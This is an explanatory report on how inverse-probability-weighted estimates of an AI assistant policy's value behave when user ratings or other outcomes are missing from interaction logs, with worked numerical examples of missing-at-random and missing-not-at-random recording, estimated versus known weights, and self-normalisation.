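# Unrecorded outcomes in interaction logs: when inverse-probability-weighted estimates of an AI policy's value stay unbiased

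## Interaction logs, policy value and the ways outcomes go missing

An interaction log is a developer's record of the exchanges between a deployed AI system and its users. Developers use these logs to learn how often the system succeeds, or how often a changed version of it would succeed. But many logged interactions have no recorded outcome, because the user gave no rating or closed the window halfway, or because the run crashed. Inverse probability weighting is a statistical method for handling these gaps. It gives more weight to outcomes that were less likely to be recorded, so that one rated session of a rarely rated kind stands in for the many similar sessions that nobody rated. The method can completely remove the bias from missing outcomes, or it can fail with no visible sign in the data, depending largely on why the outcomes are missing.

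### A policy and its value

Suppose an AI assistant gets only coding and writing requests. It can answer at once or ask a clarifying question first. When the session ends, the user may mark it a success or a failure. The request is the *context*, X, the assistant's response is the *action*, A, and the user's mark is the *outcome*, R, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Most papers call R the reward. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each context, and π(a|x) is the probability that policy π picks action a in context x. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the same scheme to the home page of a streaming service, where the context is the user and the time of day, the action is the playlist or podcast on display, and the outcome is whether the user plays it.

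The *policy value* is the average outcome the policy would obtain over all the interactions of interest, recorded or not:

V(π) = E[ Σ_a π(a|X) r(X,a) ]

Here r(X,a) is the mean outcome of action a in context X, and the expectation is over contexts as they arrive. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* (2023) gives the same definition in different notation. The following example uses invented figures for the assistant.

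| Request | Share of sessions | Success rate, answering at once | Success rate, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Writing | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose the deployed assistant answers at once with probability 0.8 on every request and otherwise asks first. Its success rate is then 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54 on coding and 0.76 on writing. The value of this policy is 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.672. A new rule that always asks first on coding and never on writing would have a value of 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the change is worth making.

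Instead of that table, the developer has a log that the deployed assistant produced. The deployed rule is the *logging policy*, π0, and the proposed rule is the *target policy*, π. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the target policy's value from the logging policy's log. When a developer judges a deployed system from its own log, the two policies are the same. In the standard set-up, which *Double Clipping* (2023) lays out, each log entry holds the context, the action, the outcome and the probabilities with which the logging policy chose among the actions. It holds no outcome for the actions that the logging policy didn't choose. If the assistant answered a coding request at once, the log doesn't show how a clarifying question would have gone. The *policy weight*, π/π0, corrects for this.

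The standard set-up assumes that the log always contains the outcome of the action taken. Real logs need one more column, O, which is 1 if the log contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. The *recording probability*, e, is the probability that O is 1, given whatever that probability depends on, and the *recording weight* is its inverse, 1/e. This approach assumes that R has a value even when O is 0. For example, a user who left without clicking anything was still satisfied or dissatisfied, and V(π) includes that session. The assumption is natural when a user doesn't give a rating, but less so when a user leaves in disgust, because one could argue that leaving is itself the outcome.

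### Three kinds of gap

The mildest gap occurs when the log keeps a session but leaves its outcome blank, so the analyst sees X and A and lacks only R. This is normal for a chat product. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 sampled users had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns, and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of those turns (0.6%). About 2% of conversations contained any rating. The logs still held all the prompts and responses, so the researchers could look for satisfaction in the wording of users' later messages instead.

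Small supervised deployments collect feedback far more consistently. For an AI agent that assists with clinical genomics, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, with individual participants ranging from 66.7% to 100%. The figure is approximate. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations, so they could not tell whether one without feedback was an eligible session that belonged in the denominator or was outside the study's scope. One piece of feedback could also cover several conversations. They present the ratio as a conservative lower bound on coverage.

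A session can also stop partway, as when an agent run of twenty planned steps crashes after the twelfth action, or a user closes the window in the middle of an exchange. Statisticians call this pattern monotone missingness, meaning that once one step is missing, all later steps are missing too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study it in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. In their main set-up, the session ends right after an action, so the log of the crashed run would contain twelve contexts, twelve actions and the outcomes of the first eleven steps. The twelfth outcome and all later contexts would be missing. If the only outcome is a mark at the end, as with the assistant, the log contains no outcome for that session.

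In a long interaction, some outcomes can go unrecorded while the interaction continues. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of a chronically ill patient who skips a quality-of-life questionnaire while the clinic keeps recording lab results and vital signs. An analyst is much better off in this case than when the interaction stops, because the next context is recorded and carries some information about the missing outcome.

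Some sessions never enter the log because users opt out of data sharing or delete their chats, a filter drops some accounts, or the software that reports usage fails before it sends anything. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a sample of consumer ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to December 2025 that leaves out users who opted out of model training, users who report an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. It also excludes enterprise messages. For the version current in October 2026, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) adds Codex, the company's coding agent, to the exclusions and warns that the data "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". The release measures what people use ChatGPT for and contains no success rates, but a success rate from the same sample would have the same exclusions. Whether that matters depends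 on which interactions the developer cares about. A developer who only wants the value of a policy for consenting adult consumers does not need enterprise traffic.

For a session that never entered the log, the analyst has no X, A or R, and at most a total from another source. OpenAI had the total number of messages for each day and used it to weight the sample so that each day's share matched its true share of the month's traffic. This offsets changes over time in the logging infrastructure, and the correction is small, with no weight above 1.5. The weighting cannot correct for differences between deleted chats and the chats that users kept on the same day.

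A session with no recorded rating can later disappear from the log entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses conversations in which users of Anthropic's Claude clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic retains those for longer than ordinary chats. Of the rated conversations in October and November 2024, 75.7% and 73.4% respectively were positive. The paper notes that the raters are self-selected and advises against comparing these rates with rates from general traffic. An analyst can see what sort of conversation goes unrated only until the ordinary chats expire, after which those sessions have no entry at all.

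### Why the outcome is missing

The problem depends on both how much an analyst can see and what made O equal to 0. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, state it as a set of independence conditions between variables. The version here adapts theirs to a log in which only the outcome can be blank. The sign ⟂ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "holding fixed".

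Outcomes are **missing completely at random** when O ⟂ (X, A, R). For example, a server fault might wipe the final mark from one session in twenty, regardless of what happened in the session. The sessions that keep their marks are then a random sample of all sessions, so the developer loses only some precision. A fault that occurs mostly when long coding sessions overload the server would not meet this condition.

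Outcomes are **missing at random** when O ⟂ R | X, A. Recording may depend on the context and the action, but among sessions with the same context and action, successes and failures are equally likely to be recorded. The recording probability is then a function e(X,A). For example, an interface might request ratings more often on coding tasks, so that users rate 60% of coding sessions and 10% of writing sessions, with satisfaction making no difference within either type.

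The name suggests that such a gap does no harm, and Mohan and Pearl note that several authors have called it a misnomer. In the running case coding now supplies 80% of the marks though it is only 40% of the traffic. The plain average of the recorded marks comes to 0.584, against a true value of 0.672. But the recorded success rates *within* coding and *within* writing, 0.54 and 0.76, are both right, and an analyst who gives each type of request its proper share of traffic gets back to 0.672. (Rubin also proved that for some kinds of inference, missingness at random lets the analyst leave the reasons for the gaps out of the model altogether.)

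Outcomes are **missing not at random** when O still depends on R once X and A are fixed, so the recording probability is e(X,A,R). For example, satisfied users may be less likely to rate a session. Suppose the assistant answered at once in 1,000 coding sessions, of which 500 succeeded. If users rate 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the log holds 50 successes, 150 failures and 800 blanks. The recorded success rate is 25%, while the true rate is 50%. Holding the context and the action fixed does not remove this bias, because recording still depends on the outcome among sessions that share both. Wei and colleagues show that when recording depends on the reward, the mean of the recorded rewards in a given state and action usually differs from the true mean.

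This case is awkward because a very different one produces the same log. If only 250 of the 1,000 sessions had succeeded and every user had a 20% chance of leaving a mark, the log would again hold 50 successes, 150 failures and 800 blanks. The outcomes would then be missing completely at random among these sessions, and the recorded success rate of 25% would be correct. Nothing computed from X, A, O and the recorded values of R can distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own setting and say that the choice has to rest on context and subject-matter knowledge.

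There is some reason to think that satisfied users leave without giving feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages were positive feedback, while 26.51% were renewed attempts at the same task with some feedback on what to change. They explain the rarity of praise by saying that users often end the conversation once satisfied. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the low count without asking the users who left. Good outcomes can also be more likely to be recorded than bad ones. Wang and colleagues point to film ratings, where people tend to rate what they like, so a log can fill up with five-star ratings. An analyst who knows only that recording depends on the outcome therefore cannot tell whether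 the recorded average is too high or too low.

Which of these labels fits also depends on which columns the analyst keeps. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define missingness at random relative to a chosen set of variables. If the analyst deletes the request-type column from the log in which the interface requests ratings more often on coding tasks, the outcomes become missing not at random, even though the users and the interface have not changed. Coding sessions fail more often and are rated more often, so overall about 38% of failures are rated, compared with only 26% of successes. Adding columns is not always safe either, since Mathur and colleagues show that an extra, fully recorded variable can create a dependence that was not there without it.

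"Missing at random" has several definitions. Rubin's original condition concerns the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while a stronger condition must hold for every pattern that could occur. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) examines this distinction in detail. This report uses the stronger definition throughout because it is the one that supports claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples, which are the claims at issue in evaluating a policy.

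For sessions that stop partway, the same conditions apply at each step. Wang and colleagues call a dropout missing at random if, given everything logged up to and including the latest action, the exit is unrelated to the outcome and context that would have come next. This definition may cover a user who gives up after three logged error messages, but it does not cover one who leaves because the last answer was exactly right if nothing in the log indicates that satisfaction.

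Sessions that never enter the log are harder to handle than the labels make them seem, because the analyst sees nothing about them. Missingness at random allows recording to depend only on what the analyst can see. Without outside information, it therefore reduces to missingness completely at random, meaning that absence must be unrelated to context, action and outcome. Daily totals like OpenAI's relax this slightly, since absence can then vary from day to day. Even so, the condition is hard to believe for deleted chats or banned accounts.

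### Unbiased and consistent

An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate of V(π) from a log. It is *unbiased* if, for every log size n, the mean of its estimates over many logs of that size equals V(π). It is *consistent* if the chance of missing V(π) by more than any fixed margin falls to zero as the log grows. Neither property implies the other. In a log with no missing outcomes, the outcome of one randomly chosen session is an unbiased estimate of the logging policy's value, but a useless one, since it is always 0 or 1 however long the log is. Adding one imaginary success to the same log before averaging gives a biased estimate that is still consistent, because the effect of the added success shrinks to zero as the log grows. If the true value is 0.672, the estimate is too high by about 0.033 on average in a log of 9 sessions and by about 0.0003 in a log of 999.

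Papers on off-policy evaluation often use "unbiased" loosely. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues say that value estimates "remain unbiased" under ignorable missingness, which they equate with missingness at random, but their theorem proves consistency. Douglas and colleagues call the weighted estimator unbiased when they explain why they chose it, and elsewhere describe the main family of estimators as asymptotically unbiased, which is a property of the limit. The distinction usually matters little, because the important error is the one that persists as data accumulate, and "biased" in theorems about missingness not at random generally refers to that error. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, where high rewards made exit more likely, the estimate from recorded steps alone was off by about −0.60 with 500 trajectories and −0.61 with 1,000.

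A weighted estimate of a policy's value is generally exactly unbiased only when the recording probabilities are known in advance, as when the developer decides by lottery which sessions to have rated. Most analysts have to estimate the recording probability e from the log, so their estimate of the policy's value can be consistent at best. They can estimate e if recording depends only on variables the log contains. If recording depends on the outcome, or if the missing sessions left no entry, the log alone is not enough to estimate e, and the analyst needs an assumption or new data.

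## How inverse probability weighting works and what it requires

Inverse probability weighting comes from survey sampling, where the statistician decides in advance how likely each unit is to enter the sample. If a surveyor keeps each record with probability 0.1, each kept record stands for ten. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave the general estimator, which divides every sampled value by its probability of entering the sample and adds up the results. Official statistics still work this way. In Statistics Canada's *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016*, a unit's weight is the number of units in the population that it represents.

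Penn State's course page *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A surveyor makes two draws with replacement, picking the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on each draw. Their chances of appearing in the sample at least once are then 0.51, 0.36 and 0.75. If the surveyor draws the first two farms, the estimate of the total is 11/0.51 + 6/0.36 = 38.24. The possible estimates range from 16.67 to 54.90, and none equals 42, but their mean, weighted by each sample's probability, is exactly 42.

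The proof takes one line. Let O_i be 1 if farm i enters the sample, p_i the probability of that, and y_i the farm's wheat. Then

E[ Σ_i O_i y_i / p_i ] = Σ_i y_i E[O_i] / p_i = Σ_i y_i

because the mean of O_i is p_i. Nothing here requires p_i to be unrelated to y_i. In fact surveyors often relate them on purpose. To estimate the number of job openings in a city, Penn State suggests giving large firms a greater chance of selection, since they have most of the openings. The plain average of such a sample is too high, while the weighted estimate is unbiased and usually more precise than one from an equal-chance sample of the same size.

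### Two weights in one estimator

An outcome has to pass through two selections to reach an interaction log: the logging policy must pick the action, and then the outcome must be among those recorded. The estimator divides by both probabilities:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [ π(A_i|X_i) / π0(A_i|X_i) ] · [ O_i / e_i ] · R_i

The first bracket is the policy weight, and the second applies the recording weight. A session with no recorded outcome adds zero to the sum but still counts in n, the total number of sessions. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of weights to train policies, with a recording probability that depends only on the context.

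To see why V̂ is unbiased, take a single session and let e(X,A,R) be the recording probability, allowed to depend on anything in the brackets. Hold the context, the action and the outcome fixed, so that only O can vary:

E[ (π/π0) (O/e) R ] = E[ (π/π0) R · P(O=1 | X,A,R) / e(X,A,R) ]

If the developer has divided by the correct recording probability, the last fraction is 1 and drops out. It must also be above zero, since no weight can make up for outcomes that never reach the log. What remains is the estimator for a log without gaps:

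= E[ (π/π0) R ]

Now hold only the context fixed. The logging policy picks action a with probability π0(a|X), so

= E[ Σ_a π0(a|X) · (π(a|X) / π0(a|X)) · E[R | X, A=a] ]

= E[ Σ_a π(a|X) · E[R | X, A=a] ]

The two π0 terms cancel only if the probabilities in the weights are the ones the deployed system really used. Positivity matters here again, because the sum covers only actions that the logging policy sometimes picks. If the target policy uses any others, their contribution is missing. The last step is

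= E[ Σ_a π(a|X) r(X,a) ] = V(π)

and it requires the mean outcome *among logged sessions with action a* to equal r(X,a), the mean outcome *if a policy picked a* in that context. This is true when the action and the outcome have no common cause outside X.

The average of n such terms has the same expectation as each term, so V̂ has mean V(π) for a log of any size. The sessions need not be independent, though dependence affects the precision of V̂. But their contexts must come from the population the developer cares about, so sessions that never entered the log need separate treatment.

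*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) requires the logging policy to have some chance of picking an action only where the target policy might pick it and the outcome is not zero. Likewise, an outcome needs some chance of being recorded only where the target policy might pick the action and the outcome is not zero. If successes are scored 1 and failures 0, a log with no failures still gives an unbiased success rate, as long as the developer knows the total number of sessions and the chance that a success was recorded. If failures were scored −1, the estimate would be biased. The 2017 paper notes that developers can ensure positivity for actions in advance by deploying only policies that give every action at least a small probability. They have less control over whether users leave ratings.

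A hidden common cause of action and outcome is easy to create by accident. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experienced and succeed in 90% of sessions whatever the assistant does, while the other half succeed in 30%. The deployed system reads the user's account history and asks a clarifying question in 80% of experienced users' sessions and 20% of the others', but the log omits the account history. Sessions with a question succeed 78% of the time and sessions without one 42%. A developer who estimates π0 from this log gets 0.5 for each action and concludes that always asking would have a value of 0.78. The true value is 0.60, the same as for never asking. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) describes this failure in recommender systems, where estimated action probabilities cannot account for everything that influenced the choice.

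The developer can fix this by having the system record the probability it used for each choice, which is easy if planned before deployment. In the example, that probability is 0.8 or 0.2, so sessions with a question get a policy weight of 1.25 or 5, and the estimate for always asking has mean 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The account history is still missing from the log, but the recorded probability contains all the information about it needed to compute the weight.

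### Recording that depends on the outcome, with known probabilities

The derivation never assumes that recording is unrelated to the outcome. The recording probability e(X,A,R) can depend on the outcome R, and it still cancels. Outcomes can therefore be missing not at random, even severely so, and the weighted estimate is still exactly unbiased if the developer knows e(X,A,R) and it is never zero for cases that contribute to the policy's value. Such recording breaks ignorability, as Wei and colleagues note, but the weighting doesn't need ignorability. Ignorability matters when the developer doesn't know e, because it allows them to estimate e from the log without further assumptions about how recording depends on the outcome.

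The log of 1,000 coding sessions from the previous section has 50 recorded successes and 150 recorded failures. If users rate 10% of successes and 30% of failures, each recorded success stands for 10 sessions and each recorded failure for 3⅓, so the weighted totals are 500 successes and 500 failures. If users rate 20% of both, each record stands for 5 sessions, and the totals are 250 successes and 750 failures. The weighting is correct in either case if the rating probabilities are right.

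Using e(X,A,R) also handles hidden common causes of recording and outcome. For example, users in a hurry might fail more often and rate less often, and nothing in the log would identify them. Recording then depends on the outcome even once context and action are fixed, but the weight requires only the average chance of recording for each combination of context, action and outcome. Wang and colleagues rely on the same property for sessions that stop partway. Their weights use an exit probability that may depend on the reward and next state that the exit leaves unrecorded, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating that probability.

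Sometimes developers know e because they selected the records themselves. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) published a log from Criteo, a display-advertising company. The context is a user and a banner with one to six slots, the action is the set of products that fills the slots, and the outcome is whether the user clicks. The logging policy filled the slots partly at random and stored the probability of every choice. To reduce file size, the researchers kept every click but only a random 10% of the impressions without one. So e depends only on the outcome, and is 1 for a click and 0.1 for a non-click.

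Without weights, this selection would greatly inflate the estimated click rate. For one-slot banners, the published log has about 21 million impressions, which represent about 203 million. Lefortier and colleagues estimate the logging policy's click rate on the full set at 0.54%. The unweighted click rate among the impressions they kept works out to about 5.1%, more than nine times too high.

The published log has no rows for the discarded impressions, so its users don't know n, the original number of impressions. Lefortier and colleagues estimate n by counting each click once and each kept non-click ten times. Non-clicks have an R of 0, so they add nothing to the weighted sum of outcomes, and for the click rate they matter only in this count. The count is unbiased, but dividing one random quantity by another generally introduces bias, so the researchers expect a small bias in the final estimate,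 which disappears as the log grows. If they had published n, users could have computed an exactly unbiased estimate.

Software monitoring works in a similar way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data on how software runs, recommends tail sampling, in which operators decide whether to keep the record of a request after it has finished. This is useful because most requests succeed without delay, and operators seldom need all of those records. A team that runs AI agents could keep every crashed run and one successful run in a hundred. The team can later recover figures for all its runs only if it keeps the sampling probabilities with the data. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification provides for this by storing with each record a number computed from its sampling probability.

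Known weights also allow a partial check. Replacing R with 1 in the derivation gives an expectation of 1, so the average of (π/π0)(O/e) over all sessions should be close to 1. Lefortier and colleagues ran this test on a series of target policies. For a policy that fills banners uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 with one-slot banners but 0.37 with five-slot banners, where the estimates have a very high variance. An average far from 1 is a clear warning, but one near 1 is weaker evidence because it can't confirm how recording depends on the outcome. In the log of 1,000 coding sessions, for example, the recording weights average exactly 1 under both sets of recording probabilities.

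### Four estimates from one log

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions, all with the same type of request. The logging policy takes action a, answering at once, 80% of the time, and action b, asking first, 20% of the time. The target policy reverses these shares. Action a succeeds in half of sessions and b in 80%, so the target policy's true value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. Users mark the outcome in 50% of sessions with a and 10% of sessions with b, regardless of whether the session succeeded. If every count comes out at its expected value, the log looks like this:

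| Action | Sessions | Outcomes recorded | Recorded successes | Policy weight | Recording weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 2 |
| b | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 4 | 10 |

Here are four ways to estimate the target policy's value from it.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, blanks filled with zero | (0.25 × 2,000 + 4 × 160) / 10,000 | 0.114 |
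| Policy-weighted average of recorded cases | (0.25 × 2,000 + 4 × 160) / (0.25 × 4,000 + 4 × 200) | 0.633 |
| Average within each action, then apply π | 0.2 × 2,000/4,000 + 0.8 × 160/200 | 0.74 |
| Both weights | (0.25 × 2 × 2,000 + 4 × 10 × 160) / 10,000 | 0.74 |

Filling blanks with zero treats all 5,800 unmarked sessions as failures. It is an easy mistake to make, because a database may store a missing mark as 0 and standard evaluation code will accept it. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, derive the resulting shortfall, which is the target policy's average of the mean outcome times the chance that it goes unrecorded. In this log that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.626, exactly the gap between 0.114 and 0.74. (Despite the title, recording in their model depends only on the user's context and the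 item's position on the screen, so in the terms used here the outcomes are missing at random.)

The second method divides by the total weight of the recorded cases, so it no longer counts blanks as failures, but it still gives action a too much weight. The policy weights would bring action a down to 20% of the total and action b up to 80% if users marked both equally often. Because users mark action a five times as often, it gets 1,000 of the 1,800 units of weight, or 56%. The estimate stays near 0.633 however large the log grows. This error is more dangerous in practice than the first method's because 0.633 is a believable success rate, while nobody would believe 0.114 for an assistant whose actions both succeed at least half the time.

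Averaging within each action avoids the problem because users' marks are a random sample of the sessions with that action. The recorded success rates of 0.5 and 0.8 are therefore both right, and averaging them using π's action probabilities gives the correct value even if the developer doesn't know how often users leave marks. With many contexts, the developer needs a success rate for every combination of context and action, which usually requires a statistical model of the outcome. Using both weights requires no such model. Each recorded success of a counts as half a success, and each recorded success of b counts as 40. The weighted successes total 7,400, and dividing by 10,000 sessions gives 0.74.

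The last two methods agree only because recording doesn't depend on success once the action is fixed. Suppose instead that users mark 20% of successes and 80% of failures after a, and 5% of successes and 30% of failures after b, with everything else unchanged. The recording rates for the two actions are still 50% and 10%, but the log now has 800 recorded successes for a and 80 for b. The success rates therefore appear to be 0.2 for a and 0.4 for b, and applying π gives 0.36. Applying both weights also gives 0.36 if the developer uses the recording rates by action. If the developer knows the four true recording probabilities, the weighted successes are 0.25 × 800/0.2 + 4 × 80/0.05 = 7,400, and the estimate is 0.74 again.

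Positivity fails if users never mark a session with b. Then only sessions with a contribute, and the estimate that uses both weights falls to 0.10. Dividing by the total weight instead of by 10,000 gives 0.50, which is the success rate of a. Checking the average weight does reveal this failure, because the average is 0.2 instead of 1.

When a developer only wants to evaluate the deployed assistant, π = π0, so every policy weight is 1 and the estimator reduces to (1/n) Σ_i O_i R_i / e_i. In the original example it gives (2 × 2,000 + 10 × 160) / 10,000 = 0.56, which is the true value of the logging policy. The complete-case estimate is 2,160 successes out of 4,200 marks, or 0.514, which is too low because the less successful action gets most of the marks. A dashboard that reports the average rating of a live system therefore needs the recording weight as much as an off-policy evaluation does.

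### What estimated and self-normalised weights do to unbiasedness

Suppose the developer of the assistant doesn't know the weights in advance and uses frequencies from the log instead. Let n(a) be the number of sessions with action a and m(a) the number of those with a recorded outcome. The estimated action probability is n(a)/n, the estimated recording probability is m(a)/n(a), and each recorded outcome of a gets the weight

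(1/n) · π(a) · n/n(a) · n(a)/m(a) = π(a)/m(a)

This is the same as averaging the recorded outcomes within each action and then weighting those averages by π. The third and fourth methods in the example are therefore the same when the weights come from simple frequencies.

Estimated weights make the estimate biased in small logs. With only 100 sessions, there is a 13% chance that the log has no recorded outcome for b. In those logs the estimated weights leave b out, so the mean estimate over many logs is about 0.655 instead of 0.74. With 10,000 sessions, both that chance and the bias are practically zero. Known weights avoid this bias in logs of any size, because the logs with several recorded successes of b make up for the logs with none. But a single unbiased estimate can still be very poor. In a log of 100 sessions, each recorded success of b adds 0.4 to the estimate, so three of them push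 it above 1, which is impossible for a success rate.

Estimated weights can be the better choice even for a developer who knows the true ones. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove this for policy weights in a single-decision setting in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. In large logs, estimated action probabilities usually give a smaller mean squared error (the squared bias plus the variance) than the true ones, and never a larger one. Estimating them separately for each context reduces the error further, even if the logging policy ignored the context. Estimated probabilities help because they correct for chance imbalances. For example, if the logging policy happened to pick b in 23% of sessions instead of 20%, only the estimated weight adjusts for the surplus. Zhou and colleagues show that estimating the weights amounts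 to adding an outcome model to them, as a doubly robust estimator does. However, estimating the weights increases the bias in small samples.

Takahashi and colleagues found something similar for recording weights. In their simulations, the estimator that used the true recording probabilities was unbiased but had high variance. The estimator with the lowest error used the average recording rate at each screen position instead, which introduced some bias but reduced the variance. At the strongest setting of position bias, its mean squared error was about 88% lower than that of the estimator that used policy weights alone. That result is for logs of 1,000 entries, where variance is a large part of the error. In a much larger log, the remaining bias would make up a larger share of the error.

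Another common change is self-normalisation, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is then a weighted average, so it stays within the range of the outcomes. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) identifies the plain version with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the self-normalised one with the Hájek estimator, also from survey sampling. The self-normalised version is biased because its denominator is random. If the log has only one recorded outcome, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that outcome, whatever the target policy. As long as the weights include the recording weight, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the estimator is consistent. The 0.633 in the example is a self-normalised estimate that leaves out the recording weight, so its error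 doesn't shrink as n grows.

Most practitioners accept the small bias to get a lower variance, and the reduction can be large. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports simulations on rankings of 14 items in which self-normalising a weighted estimator raised the squared bias from about 1 to 4 and cut the variance from about 314 to 6.5.

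Jeunen and Gupta argue for a different correction. Choose a baseline β, subtract it from every outcome before weighting, and add it back at the end:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ_i W_i (R_i − β)

where W is the full weight. Since W averages 1 in expectation, β cancels, and the estimate is exactly unbiased for any β fixed in advance. (Failures no longer contribute zero, so they too must have some chance of being recorded.) The variance is lowest at β = Cov(W, WR)/Var(W). Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large logs self-normalisation behaves like this estimator with β set to the policy value itself, which is generally not the best choice. They prove it for policy weights, but the argument uses only independent sessions and bounded weights with mean 1, so it also covers the product of both weights when the developer knows e.

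Estimating the best β from the same log brings back a bias of order 1/n. Developers who need exact unbiasedness can split the log into parts, estimate β on one part, compute V̂_β on the others, and average the results over the splits. This works because any value of β gives an unbiased estimate, so an error in β only makes the estimate less precise. Splitting the log doesn't remove the bias caused by an error in e.

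## Estimating the weights when missingness is ignorable

A developer who doesn't know the recording probability e can estimate it from the log if outcomes are missing at random. Statisticians call such missingness *ignorable*. The term comes from a theory about other methods and has a narrower meaning for weighting.

### What an analyst can ignore

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes outcomes to be missing. The answer depends on the kind of inference. Likelihood methods compare candidate values of an unknown quantity, such as a success rate, by how probable each makes the observed data. Bayesian methods combine these probabilities with prior beliefs. Rubin proved that an analyst using either kind of method can ignore the process if outcomes are missing at random and the parameters of the recording process are *distinct* from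 those of the outcomes, so that knowing one set gives no information about the other.

Suppose a log records each outcome with probability e, whether it is a success or a failure, and let r be the success rate for some context and action. A recorded success has probability e·r, a recorded failure has probability e·(1−r), and a blank has probability (1−e)·r + (1−e)·(1−r) = 1−e. Multiplying these probabilities over all sessions gives one factor that contains only e and another that contains only r, so the value of r that best fits the log is the same whatever e is. If users instead skip the mark after 90% of successes and 70% of failures, a blank has probability 0.9·r + 0.7·(1−r), which depends on r, so the product no longer splits into those two factors.

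Distinctness would fail if a team showed rating prompts more often where it already knew the assistant did badly. The frequency of prompts would then be evidence about the success rate. An analyst who ignored that frequency would lose information, but the estimate would usually still be sound.

Rubin also required the data to be "observed at random" for claims about bias, meaning that whether a value is recorded must not depend on the recorded values either. Even then, the claims generally hold only among logs with the same pattern of missing values.

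In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the condition and explain which claims need which. Data are *realised* missing at random if the condition holds for the data set at hand, and *everywhere* missing at random if it holds for every data set that could have arisen. Suppose users mark every success but only half of failures, and one day all ten sessions happen to be marked. The realised condition holds automatically because the log has no blanks, and a likelihood analysis of that day's log is sound. The everywhere condition fails because some failures would go unmarked on other days, and over many days the average recorded mark is too high. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle once disagreed in print about such a complete data set. Heitjan called it missing at random and Diggle said it was not, because, as Seaman and colleagues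 explain, they were using different definitions.

The claim that a weighted estimate is unbiased requires the everywhere condition. If sessions are independent and go through the same recording process, the condition reduces to O ⟂ R | X, A for each session. For interactions that stop partway, Wang and colleagues apply a similar condition at every step.

When missingness is ignorable, an analyst can estimate the recording probability e without knowing the values of the missing outcomes. The analyst still needs e, which a likelihood analysis would drop, because a weighted estimate divides by it.

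### Fitting the recording probability

The log contains X, A and O for every session, even those without a recorded outcome, so estimating e(X,A) is an ordinary classification problem with O as the label and the context and action as features. The analyst fits a classifier to all the sessions and uses its predicted probability, ê, to weight the recorded ones. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, begin with logistic regression, but any classifier works if its probabilities are accurate.

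In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) provided the theory for regression models. Their weighted estimators are consistent if the data are missing at random and the analyst either knows the recording probabilities or has a correct parametric model of them.

If recording depended on the outcome, R, the classifier would have to include R as a feature. But R is blank in every session with O = 0, so the analyst would have no unrecorded sessions with a known R to fit the classifier to.

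A classifier can predict O accurately and still give poor weights. Only 0.6% of turns in the log of Google's coding assistant have a rating, so always predicting "no rating" would be right 99.4% of the time but useless for weighting. A better check than accuracy is the average of O/ê, which should be close to 1 both overall and within every large group of sessions, such as all coding requests.

The features should include every variable that predicts both recording and the outcome. In the example where users rated coding sessions more often than writing sessions, leaving out the type of request gave an estimate of 0.584 instead of 0.672. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out how including other variables affects a survey mean in which each respondent's weight is the inverse of the response rate in their group.

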